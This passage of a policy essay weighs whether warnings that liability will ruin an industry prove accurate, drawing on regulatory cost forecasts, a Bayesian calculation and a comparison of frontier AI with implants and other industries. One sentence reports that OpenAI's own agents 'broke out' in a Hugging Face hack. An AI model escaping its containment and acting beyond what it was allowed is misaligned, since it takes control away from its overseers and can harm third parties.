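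Products that nobody built are even harder to count. Masnick argues that online markets improve through many failed attempts. Lycos, AltaVista and Excite came before Google, which learned from their mistakes. If liability had stopped the early search engines, Google might never have appeared, and nobody would have known about the loss. According to the Jotwell review of Carrier's study, few later copying technologies would have reached the market if the Supreme Court had outlawed the Betamax. This is plausible for devices used mainly for copying, but nobody can check it because the Court ruled the other way.

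Judges and legislators may also have heeded the warnings. The Supreme Court ruled narrowly in Grokster and Aereo, and broader rulings might have done the predicted damage.

All of this makes warnings look less reliable than they are. People also forget routine false alarms from small trade groups, which makes warnings look more reliable, but this effect is probably smaller because a false alarm at least leaves a quotation for someone to find.

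### Forecasts of what regulation will cost

Researchers can check more forecasts in regulation, because US agencies have had to estimate the costs of their major rules since 1981. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such forecasts with later costs, mostly for environmental and workplace safety rules. The agencies' forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of 28 rules and too low for three, according to *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* (Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues, 2006).

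Some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), the working paper behind the article, describes a 1976 rule on coke ovens. Companies spent far less on it than forecast, mainly because they didn't fully comply. The two main federal agencies underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it.

In other cases, people adapted. One estimate was that a limit on a chemical in cattle would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy only three.

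Companies' forecasts have generally been worse than the agencies'. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes an early study in which industry overestimated capital costs for four of five rules and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did so for three of five. For US fuel rules, industry forecast price increases that were nearly two to six times the actual ones. But Oosterhuis and colleagues found little evidence that companies knowingly gave biased figures. A company that doesn't yet know how it will comply has reason to assume a high cost, and may not look hard for a cheaper method until it has to.

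The closest parallel to a prediction that an industry will die comes from the regulation of vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1974 the federal workplace safety agency was considering a limit of 1 part per million in factory air. Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* quotes an industry statement that any limit below 50 parts per million would mean "liquidation of a major industry". The agency adopted the 1 part per million limit. Compliance cost about $20 million a year, according to The American Prospect, although the agency's consultant had forecast $109 million for looser limits and thought the adopted one impossible. PVC prices rose about 6 percent. Within a year, a manufacturer had commercialized a process for removing the gas from the plastic.

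That article, by the economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges, lists a dozen such cases, and in all but one the forecast was at least double the actual cost. Harrington and colleagues object that some of these comparisons measure an early forecast against a later forecast rather than against actual spending. They add that protests can delay a rule, giving companies time to find cheaper methods. A forecast may then look too high even if it was right for the original date.

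#### Are the forecasts biased or just bad?

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, doubts that this research proves agencies' forecasts are biased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, so the best forecast is $100 million. That forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, which averages to 1.33 times the cost even though the forecaster made no systematic mistake.

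Simpson compared cost forecasts with later costs for 18 rules and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average, though 18 rules are too few to exclude a modest bias. Individual forecasts were often badly wrong, ranging from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much.

Later reviews haven't settled the question. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports ten cost forecasts that were too high, two that were too low and none within 25 percent of the outcome. But nine of the ten high forecasts came from a set of appliance standards and a single loan program. One of the low forecasts was for a renewable fuel rule, under which the price of credits in 2013 exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent.

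*A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. The most common reasons for error were wrong assumptions about what would have happened without the rule and too little allowance for new technology. An earlier version, from 2021, reports that for nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the EPA expected.

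This research is a good reason to discount claims that companies can't adapt to a new duty, but it is less useful for judging claims about damages. A factory can look for a cheaper way to reduce pollution, but a company that has already copied 482,000 books can't use new technology to reduce what it owes for them. Regulators can also loosen a rule that proves too expensive, as the EPA did with renewable fuel, and Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that such flexibility is not unusual. A judge can reduce an award, but companies can't count on that.

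### An illustrative calculation

A warning is informative only if people make it more often when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule shows how much it should change someone's mind. If p is the probability of ruin before the warning, t is how often people issue the warning when ruin is coming, and f is how often they issue it when ruin is not coming, the new probability is:

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

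In a hypothetical set of 2,000 rulings against technology companies, 100, or 5 percent, would ruin an industry. Suppose trade groups issue a general warning before 95 percent of the ruinous rulings and 70 percent of the others. That makes 95 correct warnings and 1,330 false ones, so such a warning should raise the probability of ruin from 5 percent to only about 7 percent.

Now suppose the warning is specific and names suppliers that have given notice or insurers that have refused cover. Such evidence isn't always available, so people can issue this kind of warning before only half of the 100 ruinous rulings, but they issue it before only 5 percent of the 1,900 others. That makes 50 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so the probability that a ruling will be ruinous after such a warning rises to about 34 percent. DuPont's 1993 notice to implant makers was close to this kind of evidence, because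 its customers could check whether the shipments stopped.

In the same example, a ruling that prompts no general warning has less than a 1 percent chance of being ruinous. Meta and Google did not predict ruin after the Los Angeles verdict on addictive design. That is some evidence that they didn't expect it, although public companies also have reasons not to alarm their shareholders.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. The record is so small that it is also consistent with a starting probability of 20 percent. From there, the general warning raises the probability to 25 percent and the specific one raises it to 71 percent.

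### Which past industries does frontier AI resemble?

The starting figure for frontier AI depends on which past cases we compare it with. Online music and search are reasonable comparisons for copyright suits, but poor ones for suits over injuries. Medical implants, vaccines and light aircraft are closer comparisons for injury suits. But these industries are well-known examples because lawsuits hurt them, so they show how liability can do damage, not how often it does.

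Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where general-purpose suppliers might well abandon their riskiest customers, as suppliers did with implant makers. They see this danger where harm is hard to predict and many customers are small firms likely to go bankrupt.

Companies that sell access to general-purpose models fit the description fairly well. A model developer could keep its other customers but refuse to serve startups that make medical or companionship apps, if they brought in little money and led to many liability claims. The startups might close while the developer's sales hardly changed.

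The comparison is much weaker for harm that doesn't come through a particular group of customers. OpenAI could not have prevented the Hugging Face hack by dropping a customer, because its own agents broke out. A developer also designs its model and can often monitor and change it, whereas DuPont had no control over plastic inside a patient.

Withdrawal is more dangerous in AI because only a few companies make the most capable models. If two or three of them stopped serving a startup's field, the startup might have no other supplier. Downloadable models would be a partial substitute, but the startup would then probably have to face liability claims alone.

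The leading AI developers have far more capital than Vitek, the implant maker that went bankrupt. They could survive awards that would close a startup, so liability is more likely to reduce the number of AI companies than to end the industry. But their wealth also makes them more attractive to sue, as it did DuPont, which supplied the Teflon for Vitek's implants.

Delay would probably hurt AI developers more than it hurt the device makers that held back products during suits lasting about seven years. AI developers replace their models quickly; Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and February 2026. But a developer may have replaced the disputed model long before a trial, in which case withdrawing it would do little harm.

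US courts can hold foreign sellers liable too, which limits the advantage that foreign competitors would gain in the American market. Sony, a Japanese company, was sued in the US. American developers could still be at a disadvantage if they faced liability at home for models they sold abroad. A US court might also struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer that posted a model online for anyone to download.

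The biggest difference from the tested cases is the size of the possible harm. None of them involved a product that could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage. Nuclear power comes closer, but Congress capped its liability. After a catastrophe, liability might well bankrupt the developer, as predicted. But that is a weak argument against liability, because it means only that the developer could not pay for the harm it caused.

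It seems reasonable to start with around a 5 percent chance that ordinary injury suits would kill the frontier AI industry, though the record can't establish that figure. The chance that they would drive out some small developers or end some risky uses should be considerably higher, because the warnings that came true were about losses of that kind.

### Questions for the next warning

Some questions would have exposed the weak points of earlier warnings:

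- **What would the court actually order?** Sony's lawyer feared damages of $250 for every taped program, but a court could have chosen a modest royalty.
- **How did the speaker calculate the total?** The trade groups supporting Anthropic counted seven million works, and the final list had about 482,000.
- **Could the company change what it does?** PVC makers found a new process, whereas Ross Intelligence could not get a license from Westlaw's owner.
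- **Has anyone already paid a price for believing the warning?** A supplier that gives up sales is better evidence than a lobbyist who gives a speech.
- **Can the speaker make the prediction come true?** Google closed its own Spanish news service.
- **What result would prove the speaker wrong?**

Adam Thierer warned that small and open-source AI developers "could be decimated" without Section 230 protection. His warning fails the last test because he gives no date or number.

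A testable version would start with a list, as of January 1, 2027, of 200 American AI developers that have fewer than 50 employees and have released their own model. The forecast is that by December 31, 2029, at least 20 of them will have gone out of business or withdrawn a model after someone sued them, or threatened in writing to sue, over their model's output. If Congress extends Section 230 to AI before then, the forecast is void.

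Requiring a written claim matters because many startups fail anyway, and a founder may prefer to blame lawyers. Even with that requirement, some companies on the list would have closed without the lawsuit, so the count would tend to favor Thierer. He wrote "could", not "will", so he might put the forecast's probability well below 100 percent. Asking him for that number now, before the lawsuits come, would be useful.
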